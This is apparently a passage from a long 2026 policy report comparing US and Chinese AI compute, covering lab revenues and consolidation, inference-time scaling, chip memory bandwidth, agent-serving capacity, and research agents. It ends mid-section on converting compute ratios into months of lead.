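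China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. If that ratio held in August 2026, the six were earning about $10 billion a year between them. One reason is their lower prices. A million tokens of output cost about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download most Chinese models and run them without paying the developer. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that text and general assistants bring in little money inside China, although people there do pay for video generation. It also reported that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model.

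The large technology companies are much safer, since they can pay for AI with profits from shopping, games and advertising. Wu and colleagues found that these profits also let them do research in more areas. Alibaba and ByteDance were hiring for robotics and wearable devices, while DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on language models and products built on them.

China's field of AI developers was already shrinking before Washington restricted remote access in November 2026. Caixin Global reported that several of the start-ups once known as China's "AI Tigers" had stopped developing their own large models as costs rose. In June 2026, the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ‘hundred model’ war shifts to enterprise value, JPMorgan says* described a crowded market consolidating into a few competitive companies.

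The November rule will probably speed this up. Hindustan Times reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones, though even Tencent expects slower training. Start-ups have smaller reserves and rent some of their compute from Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which may have less to spare when they are short themselves. Moonshot had already come close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Some start-ups are building their own data centres, but that is very expensive.

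The exits were due to a lack of capital as well as chips. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025), an online essay, estimated that a company would need to raise $35 billion to $45 billion for a 2026 frontier training system, then take at least a year to build it. Few companies can do that, and American labs manage largely because cloud companies build the data centres for them. The number of frontier labs a country can host therefore depends on both capital and chips, and the United States has far more of each.

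### One large lab or several

Dividing a country's compute among rival labs leaves each with a smaller lead. At the end of 2025, the five leading American labs together had more than twice as much compute as all of China, but OpenAI, the largest, had about 60% as much as China. If the Chinese government had pooled every chip its companies owned or rented, it could have created a lab with more compute than any in the United States.

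In practice a pooled lab would have been much smaller. About 1 million of China's 2.8 million H100e were in rented data centres abroad, where the US government can restrict access. The rest were Nvidia and Chinese chips already in use for other work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that large-scale training is harder, though still possible, with chips scattered across many developers and many of them defective. Beijing would also have to merge competing companies, some of which provinces subsidise as local champions. If it had pooled half the chips inside China, the new lab would have had about 0.9 million H100e, slightly less than Meta's.

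Pooling would achieve even less now. By IFP's October 2026 estimate, China has 3.6 million H100e inside its borders. Pooling half of that would give one project 1.8 million, about what OpenAI had a year earlier and perhaps a quarter of what it will have at the end of 2026. A single national project could still close part of the gap, but one that large would leave China's other developers with much less compute.

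Having several labs also leads to duplicated work. Competing companies keep their results secret, so each has to test many of the same ideas, and the country may pay for the same discovery several times. According to the 2025 essay, after OpenAI's o1, ideas either leaked or other labs found them independently.

Merging the US frontier labs would bring a modest gain, at least for a single model. Mertens and colleagues estimate that five times as much training compute raises a test score of 50% to between 58% and 63%. A merged lab would also avoid repeating experiments, but it would lose the independent judgment that led Anthropic and OpenAI in different directions. On this evidence, the United States gains more from several labs than it would from one, as long as each is large enough to train at the frontier.

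Competition also pushes labs to rush. OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model partly because Anthropic was ahead in coding and time was short. The pressure is stronger on Chinese start-ups, which must keep releasing models to raise the money they need to operate. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar said that for them, "stalling out is an existential risk". This pressure makes it harder for any one lab to slow down for safety.

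The number of frontier labs in the US may fall without any government decision. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Other labs would then have to outbid the top two for chips or give up competing at the frontier. Tight supply helped push up chip rental prices by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

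## Inference-time compute: longer reasoning on one question

A lab can get better answers from a finished model by using more compute on each question, which is what IFP means by inference-time compute. Test scores rise with it, but each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last. China also has enough chips to use almost any helpful amount of compute on a single question, so the American lead matters mostly for how many questions can get a large amount.

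### How a model uses extra compute

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic, roughly two operations for every weight the model uses. A model that answers in ten tokens therefore does about the same amount of calculation whether the question is easy or hard. A reasoning model first writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, and can draw on each step when it writes the next. Reinforcement learning trains it to use those extra tokens well, for example to notice a mistake and try another approach.

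Developers can also run the same question many times in parallel. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. The system can pick an answer by vote, which works if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. Checking each attempt is more powerful because it works even if right answers are rare. A computer can run a program against tests, or verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. For other questions, developers can train a second model to score the attempts.

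If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the checker always recognises a right answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
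| Average of the four | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% |

The last row shows the score on a test with equal numbers of all four kinds of problem. After the first step, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 points, so the score rises with the logarithm of compute. The problems vary so widely in difficulty that each increase brings a new group within reach. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

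### Measured scores

OpenAI published the first well-known curves of this kind when it announced o1 in September 2024, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reprints them. On a hard mathematics test, o1's accuracy rose with both the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and the compute o1 used on each question. OpenAI also reported that on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% in a single attempt. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%.

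In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with a modest amount of compute and 87.5% with 172 times as much. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase added about 5.3 points.

| Compute per puzzle, relative to the modest budget | Score |
|---|---|
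| 1 | 75.7% (measured) |
| 7 | 80.2% |
| 10 | 81.0% |
| 16 | 82.1% |
| 100 | 86.3% |
| 172 | 87.5% (measured) |

A tenfold advantage in compute per question would therefore cut o3's error rate from about 24% to 19%, and a sevenfold advantage would cut it by about 4.5 points. These interpolated figures are only a guide, because two measurements can't establish the shape of a curve and no score can rise past 100%.

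Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute improves performance as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute. By Mertens and colleagues' estimates, that increase in pretraining compute would raise a score of 50% to between 55% and 69%. The o3 result fits this range. If a tenfold increase in inference compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by the same amount on a harder test, it would raise a score of 50% to about 59%.

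Many newer models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Anthropic introduced one with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Anthropic's earlier Sonnet 4.5 on a test of fixing software bugs while using 76% fewer output tokens, according to Scalac's *Last month in AI* (2025). Anthropic reported that at the highest effort, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 points with 48% fewer tokens. The highest effort therefore used about 2.2 times as many tokens as medium effort.

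The same result shows how quickly a better model can offset an advantage in inference compute. Sonnet 4.5 was only two months old, but it needed about four times as many tokens as Opus to reach the same score. Anthropic charged more for each Opus token, so the saving in compute was probably smaller than the saving in tokens.

### Cheap physics and open mathematics

Some difficult work now takes little compute, as a 2026 test of research-level physics shows. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. Each has an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents with web search and tools for writing code. Each agent ran at its top effort setting, which for Gemini was "high". The researchers set no limit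 on spending but stopped most tasks after eight hours.

| Agent | Problems solved | Tokens used (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 37 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 211 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 607 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1,026 | $37 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 972 | $312 at list prices |

GPT-6 Astra cost $2.33 per problem. DeepSeek's smaller model, Flash, used about 27 times as many tokens and solved little more than half the problems. Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute, because a small model does less arithmetic for each one. But the two Chinese models used the most tokens and solved the fewest problems, so long reasoning did not make up for a weaker model.

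The errors help explain why. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM both used formulas from a paper about five dimensions. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. More reasoning after such a mistake only extends the wrong calculation. Opus reached the same wrong conclusion about an infinite series with and without web search, which suggests running it again would not always have helped. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so they did not measure the effect of many attempts.

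Their problems require applying known techniques to new cases. Open problems in mathematics can be much harder, and in 2026 AI agents solved several famous ones. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which OpenAI released a solution in September. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute this took. People with no formal training in mathematics prompted the agents behind some other results, presumably on ordinary budgets. However, Chandra and colleagues expect harder physics problems to require more resources.

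Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, a computer can check each proof, and an attempt costs $2.33, the same as a physics problem. A thousand attempts would cost about $2,300 and have a 10% chance of producing a proof. Ten thousand would cost about $23,000 and have a 63% chance. Ten times the compute can therefore help far more on a single hard problem with a reliable checker than it does on an average score, where it adds 5 points. More attempts don't help if the model is missing an essential idea, because its chance of success on each one is zero.

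China could easily afford this. At $2 an hour, $23,000 rents 1,000 H100s for about half a day, and IFP estimates that China has 4.6 million H100e in total. If each attempt cost a thousand times as much, the work would occupy 100,000 H100s for five days. A large Chinese company might do that for a few problems of national importance. OpenAI, which had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, could do it much more often.

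### Where the gains stop

Diminishing returns are the most obvious objection to the value of inference-time compute. Ord notes that performance often stops improving after compute per question has grown by a few orders of magnitude. The gains are largest for problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and for work that takes people a long time and methodical thought. A lab might sensibly use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard proof as on an intuitive question.

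That flexibility makes diminishing returns matter less, since a lab can use the most compute on the questions that benefit most. Training a larger model, by contrast, increases the compute needed for every question, easy or hard. But a country with fewer chips can be just as selective. Ord makes a similar point about misuse, warning that someone who needs strong performance on only a few dangerous tasks could get it from a weaker model by running it for longer.

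No amount of inference will solve some tasks until developers train a better model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more reasoning, extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also makes new tasks possible, partly by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. A lead in inference is therefore more useful to a country that also trains better models.

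Heavy inference can also improve the next model. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. The lab runs the long reasoning once, and the new model learns to reach similar answers with less reasoning.

Extra inference is also harder for a rival to copy than a method or a set of weights. Ord argues that if performance depended on using 100 times as much compute per question, stolen weights would be worth much less, because the thief would still have to pay for the compute. The same applies to weights a developer gives away.

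### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

To write a token, a chip has to read every weight the model uses from memory, and it does only a couple of operations with each one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, which take up 49 gigabytes if each is an 8-bit number. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, which is enough for 68 tokens a second. Its processor could do the arithmetic for about 20,000. With a single user, the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time. (The full model does not fit on one chip, but using several leaves the proportion roughly the same.)

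Companies reduce the waste by processing many users' requests together, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But each request has its own cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens that the chip rereads as it writes new ones. Long caches fill the memory and take up the bandwidth.

Agents have especially long caches. In the physics tests, cached input made up 90% of GPT-6 Astra's tokens and over 96% of DeepSeek's. Long-running agent work now dominates the traffic that companies serve, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

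This explains how the H20 could generate tokens faster than the H100, which Washington had banned from sale to China. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which in the example above would still be enough for 3,000 tokens a second. Its memory bandwidth is about 4 terabytes a second, a fifth more than the H100's, so it can generate 82 tokens a second, compared with the H100's 68. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* found that the H20 had a 20% higher peak rate of tokens per second, with 25% less delay between tokens when it served few users at once. The H100 is faster when arithmetic is the limit, as when a chip processes long new inputs.

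Counting chips by arithmetic speed therefore understates what the H20 gave China. China's 1.5 million H20s make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute, measured in H100 equivalents. But they would supply about 9% of the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022, which Epoch AI estimated in 2026 at 70 million terabytes a second.

The H200 and H100 also differ in memory. IFP explains that they have the same processor die, but the H200 has six stacks of newer memory instead of five older ones, which makes it better at inference. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second from memory, and the B200, from the Blackwell generation, reads 8.

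### The Inference Performance Index

Bandwidth alone is also an incomplete measure, because a large model runs on many chips that have to exchange data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November to account for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. On this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s.

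On this measure, American chips have moved far ahead of the H20. The H200 outperforms the H20 in both arithmetic and memory, so China's H20s are equivalent to fewer than 190,000 GB300s. The real gap may be smaller, because the GB300 fell well short of its predicted output in Epoch's test.

Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents in mid-2026, but only 50% of its peak arithmetic speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Google's TPU v7 supplied another 14%. Chinese companies have had to smuggle or rent Blackwells, so they are short of the chips that matter most for long reasoning and agents.

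The American advantage may grow more slowly from here. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on Epoch's index, compared with an eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300.

### Falling prices

An advantage in inference may not last, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI report which found that the cost of answering one question fell about 13-fold each year for models that scored at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. At that rate, a tenfold difference in cost disappears in about 11 months.

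Other measurements show prices falling much more slowly. Zhu (2026, *The Price of Intelligence*) collected more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted prices fell by about 52% a year, and at that rate a tenfold difference would take about three years to disappear. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. The main estimate of the annual change was 0.73 log points, and it shifted by 0.49 when Zhu dropped benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data.

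A country that can run only a tenth as much inference per question might therefore reach a given level of performance one to three years later. The delay could be longer for China because part of the fall in price comes from better chips that its companies cannot freely buy.

The leader's costs fall too, and it can spend the saving on more reasoning. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from more expensive models. Falling prices therefore help followers match last year's performance, but whoever can pay for the most compute still has an advantage in reaching the newest capabilities.

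### Access sold abroad

American companies sell their models around the world, so researchers abroad can buy the same long reasoning as researchers in the US without owning the chips. Many of the researchers who ran the physics tests, for example, work at Indian institutes, and the agent that solved 49 of their 50 problems cost them $116.

The seller decides how much reasoning to offer and what to charge for it. Ord noted in 2025 that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips*, from June 2026, reported that demand for computing exceeded supply and that the shortage held back the performance of AI tools. OpenAI was developing its own inference chip, partly to serve its models more cheaply.

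The US government can also restrict foreign access, as it briefly did in mid-2026 with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Foreign customers could instead run open Chinese models, but they would need their own chips for long reasoning. Those models were also weaker agents in the physics tests, where the better of the two solved 27 problems and GPT-6 Astra solved 49.

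## Total inference capacity: how many agents and users a country can serve

Using more compute on one task can improve the answer. Total inference capacity is how many tasks a country's chips can handle at once, and so how many people and companies its AI can serve. A sevenfold US lead matters more for total capacity than for single tasks, because China has enough compute for long reasoning on a few important questions but not on many millions of them.

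The central argument of Heim's 2025 RAND commentary is that the number of AI systems a country can deploy depends directly on its compute. He suggested thinking of these systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues you have never met. He wrote that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could deploy proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research.

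His own chart gives a lower ratio of about 6.4 to 1, with the US at 77% of compute and China at 12%. This is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 7 to 1. Because the chart also includes compute for research and training, the ratio applies to virtual employees only if both countries use the same share of their chips to run them and their models need similar amounts of compute.

### Counting agents

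The number of agents a stock of chips can run at once is:

agents = chips × share of chips running agents × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It assumes that the chips run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, and that each user wants at least 35 tokens a second. The paper calculates how many tokens a rack of 72 chips could generate if the rack handled as many requests together as its arithmetic speed allows, then adjusts the result to match 111 real tests.

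They concluded that the 3.4 million Blackwells Nvidia had sold in these racks by the end of 2025 could generate 6 billion tokens a second if each request came with 25,000 tokens of input, a typical length for a coding agent. That is about 1,750 tokens a second per chip, enough for 50 agents at 35 tokens a second each. If a country had 1 million Blackwells and used half of them for agents, it could run 25 million agents at once, each generating 126,000 tokens an hour. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

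| Assumption changed | Agents running at once |
|---|---|
| None | 25 million |
| 8,000 tokens of input per request | 84 million |
| 128,000 tokens of input per request | 2 million |
| Each agent writes 20 tokens a second | 44 million |
| Each agent writes 180 tokens a second | under 5 million |
| A fifth of the chips run agents | 10 million |
| Seven times as many chips | 175 million |

Input length changes estimated inference capacity about 40-fold, much more than a sevenfold difference in chips does. But Epoch's figure for the longest requests is probably too low, because it treats every request as new, while agents mostly reread cached material.

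The speeds of 20 and 180 tokens a second are the slowest and fastest targets in the benchmark described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve before they become too slow. Adding agents raises a system's total output but slows each one down, so any count of virtual employees depends on how fast each is assumed to work.

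The choice of model matters about as much as the length of the input. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used forecasts of memory shipments to estimate how many agents the world's AI chips from 2025 to 2027 could support. The estimate was 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 32 to 63 times as many (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so 1.9 billion of them would work about as many hours as 8 billion employees working 40 hours a week.

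A country with few chips could therefore run more agents than a country with many, if it used a model that needs less compute per agent. If the United States gets 72% of those chips and China gets 10%, matching their shares of compute since 2022, the American chips could run 22 to 43 million Fable agents and the Chinese chips could run 190 million DeepSeek agents. If both countries used DeepSeek's model, the American chips could run about 1.4 billion agents, about seven times as many as the Chinese chips.

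Heim's claim is right when both countries run the same model, but he counted AI workers without considering how good they are. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Agents also do some jobs much faster than others. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world could run only 6.8 million agents, but that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people. On tasks that involve clicking through ordinary desktop software, it found agents no faster than people.

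### Chat users and heavy users

Ordinary chat takes very little compute. Suppose each person asks for ten 1,000-token answers a day and chips are busy 55% of the time. On Epoch's figures for short requests, one Blackwell running a model the size of Kimi K2.6 could serve about 28,000 such people. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). About 25,000 Blackwells, or 1% to 2% of China's compute, could serve all of them.

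People who work with agents use far more tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. One Blackwell could serve about 84 people at that rate. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. One Blackwell could serve only three engineers at that rate. A compute lead therefore has little effect on how many people can use a chatbot, but a large effect on how many can work with a team of agents.

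### How fast the capacity is growing

In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1.

Growth in capacity has probably begun to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the total stock. In May, Epoch AI estimated that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size.

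Most Blackwell chips went to American companies, and the gain from switching to them was largest for fast agents. Nvidia reported that its GB300 racks served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at 180 tokens a second. The comparison favours the newer chip, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and said its setup might have more room to improve.

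Renting compute abroad kept China from falling further behind. The Johor and Batam sites added 700,000 H100e in 2026. If all of that came from GB300s, it would be about 280,000 chips, with more agent capacity than all of China's H20s. The November 2026 rule on remote access could therefore reduce China's agent capacity by more than remote access's share of total compute suggests.

### Agents that do AI research

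If agents can do AI research, a country that runs more of them could improve its models sooner, and better models would make better research agents. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) put agent use in its research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

The company published a second report under the same title in November. Working without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, with 79% success, and much worse at launching them (35%) or writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

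Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) noted that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers credited humans with all the central pretraining ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep this advantage for long.

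This work uses a lot of inference. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. That is still a small part of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers using an average of $10,000 a day, the annual bill would be $3.7 billion at list prices, or about 7% of Epoch AI's estimate of the company's 2026 compute budget.

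A smaller lab would find this much harder to afford. If 500 researchers each used $2,400 a day, the bill would be about $440 million a year, more than Z.ai was paying for all its compute in early 2025. A Chinese lab could use its own cheaper models instead, but those models would be worse at research.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that compute decides the race. The group also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. Critics had objected that China's large pool of talent might make up for its shortage of chips. The group replied that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so adding people helps less and less. In its model, 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, speed up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference.

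That reasoning also implies that adding agents has limited value. If progress rises smoothly between the points the group modeled, seven times as many agents would speed up research about 2.5-fold, all else equal. The bigger advantage would come from more compute for experiments. OpenAI likewise called compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, the leading company will run about 1 million AI researchers at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its compute. A rival with a seventh as much compute would need 42% of it to do the same. The leader would then have about 11 times as much compute left for experiments and everything else. Both companies would have plenty of researchers, but the rival would be short of compute to test their ideas.

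Evidence from OpenAI is mixed on how strict this limit is. Its researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months, so agents can make up for some missing chips. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its compute had grown as well. Agents worth 30% of a team's compute could not close a sevenfold gap, especially since the team with more chips would have agents too.

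### Revenue that buys more chips

Serving users also brings in money that companies can spend on more chips. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. It said this reach "gives each model advance a direct route to customers". Better models can also help a company get more work out of the chips it already has. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve its serving software and cut serving costs by 20%.

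The loop seems to work for Anthropic. Its spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By then its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, enough to cover that spending, though the company has other costs.

The six leading Chinese firms together earn about $11 billion a year from AI, a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) reported that a task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on Chinese models, $1 to $2 on the top GPT models and $2 to $4 on Claude. Many customers are evidently willing to pay several times as much for a better model.

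Giving weights away also sends revenue to other companies. According to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August, and twelve other companies were offering the model a day later. By mid-September 26 were doing so, eight of them at lower prices. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. By the same account, only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

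A shortage of chips can cost a company revenue too. A few weeks after its stock-market listing, Z.ai was apologising to users and looking for partners to share computing power, according to Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama cum să facă*.

Even so, revenue explains only part of the gap in investment. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projected Chinese AI investment of $139 billion in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027, and estimated China's buildout at 15% to 20% of American investment. That implies roughly $700 billion to $930 billion of American investment in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would cover 11% to 15% of the American total, and the six Chinese firms' revenue would cover about 8% of the Chinese total. In both countries, most of the money comes from investors and from other businesses, such as advertising and cloud services.

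The American buildout therefore depends on demand that companies do not yet have. Li and Bye calculated that if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But selling even a fifth of the new compute at current prices would require customers to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If demand falls short, prices will fall, and companies will have less revenue to spend on the next round of chips.

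### China's token volumes

China already serves AI at a very large scale. Its daily token usage rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures reported in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (Zhang, 2026). By June, daily usage had passed 500 trillion tokens, according to *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026).

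Zhang found no independent data to check the official numbers, and the latest jump is hard to explain. The volume rose by about 40% in the first three months of 2026 and then more than tripled in the next three. Epoch AI's May article cited an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter worldwide, or about 440 trillion a day, which is less than the June figure for China alone. Either use has grown extremely fast or the two counts cover different things.

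If the June figure is correct, China could still have served those 5.8 billion tokens a second with a small part of its chips. Most tokens are input, which takes less compute to process than output takes to generate. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, about 110,000 Blackwells running a model like Kimi K2.6 could handle them all. That is about 270,000 H100e, or 6% of the compute that IFP estimated for China in October. ChinaTalk's Corvino reached a similar figure of 237,000 H100e in April for all Chinese inference, including recommendation and surveillance. Chinese chips are less efficient than Blackwells, so the real share is probably higher.

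A country can therefore process large volumes of tokens despite a large compute deficit. Token volume is also a poor measure of useful work, because a weaker model may use many more tokens on the same task, as DeepSeek's did in the physics tests. Token use also varies by task. An industry analyst told Global Times that producing a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article.

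Chinese models are also popular abroad. By 26 July, they had led American models in weekly token use on OpenRouter for 13 straight weeks, and the five most-used models there were all Chinese, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). However, OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for the best price, and its figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

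Much of this foreign use runs on American chips. NVIDIA listed the American companies Baseten, DeepInfra and Together AI among those serving DeepSeek V4 Pro on Blackwells. Heim expected a shortage of compute to limit China's ability to win influence by providing AI services abroad. Open weights let Chinese developers reach foreign users without owning the chips, but American companies then earn most of the revenue, and the American government keeps control over the hardware.

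### Chips that never run agents

Many American chips do work other than running agents, such as choosing advertisements or running research experiments. If the United States used a fifth of its compute for agents, it would have only a fifth of the virtual employees that its total compute could support.

Using chips for other work lowers the number of agents and users both countries can serve, so it changes the ratio between them only if they divide their chips differently. China also uses chips for recommendation and surveillance, and DeepSeek uses over 70% of its compute for training, according to 张, so American labs are not alone in focusing on research. In a race to deploy agents, the country with more chips on other work would also have more chips to switch to running agents.

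### Whether adoption matters more than capacity

Some analysts think the number of agents a country can run matters less than how widely its companies use AI. There is good evidence of wide use in China. Global Times reported that over 30% of the country's larger manufacturers already use AI for tasks such as design, quality inspection and equipment maintenance. In Liaoning, an agent that directs calls to a public hotline cut response times by 30%.

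Uses like these need little compute. A model that spots defects on a production line can be small, and requests to a phone line are short. A country could put AI into most of its factories with a few percent of China's chips. The work of fitting AI into each business slows adoption, and a larger national stock of chips does not speed up that work. The analyst told Global Times that companies will keep paying after a trial only if AI saves money or helps them get more work done.

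But the United States may also be ahead in some kinds of adoption. Corvino estimated that Chinese companies' use of AI through paid APIs was about 40% of the American level, though he had little data. Heim also did not treat capacity as sufficient, and defined America's advantage as the ability to "deploy and integrate AI in the economy at scale".

Capacity matters most when demand exceeds it, and Epoch's researchers have seen signs of both a shortage and a glut. In May 2026 they estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to serve them. Anthropic had already reduced users' quotas at peak hours. In a shortage, the country with more chips can give agents to more of its companies, and the others have to wait or use weaker models. By October, Li and Bye were asking whether there would be enough work for the chips arriving through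 2027. In a glut, extra chips would sit idle, and the country whose companies had learned to use agents well would have the advantage.

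## How much of the compute lead becomes a capability lead

The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, but their models are only about half a year ahead. IFP estimated in October 2026 that the compute advantage alone should have produced a lead of about 13 months. On that estimate, the actual lead is roughly half the expected one, and Chinese labs make up the difference mainly by learning from American labs. How much each way of learning contributes is much less certain, and new American restrictions on rented chips and distillation have begun to test it.

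### From a ratio to months

To turn a compute ratio into months, one has to know how fast *effective compute* grows. Effective compute counts both more chips and better algorithms, so it doubles if a lab gets twice as many chips or finds a method that needs half the arithmetic. If it grows g-fold a year and one country has R times as much as another, then:

months of lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

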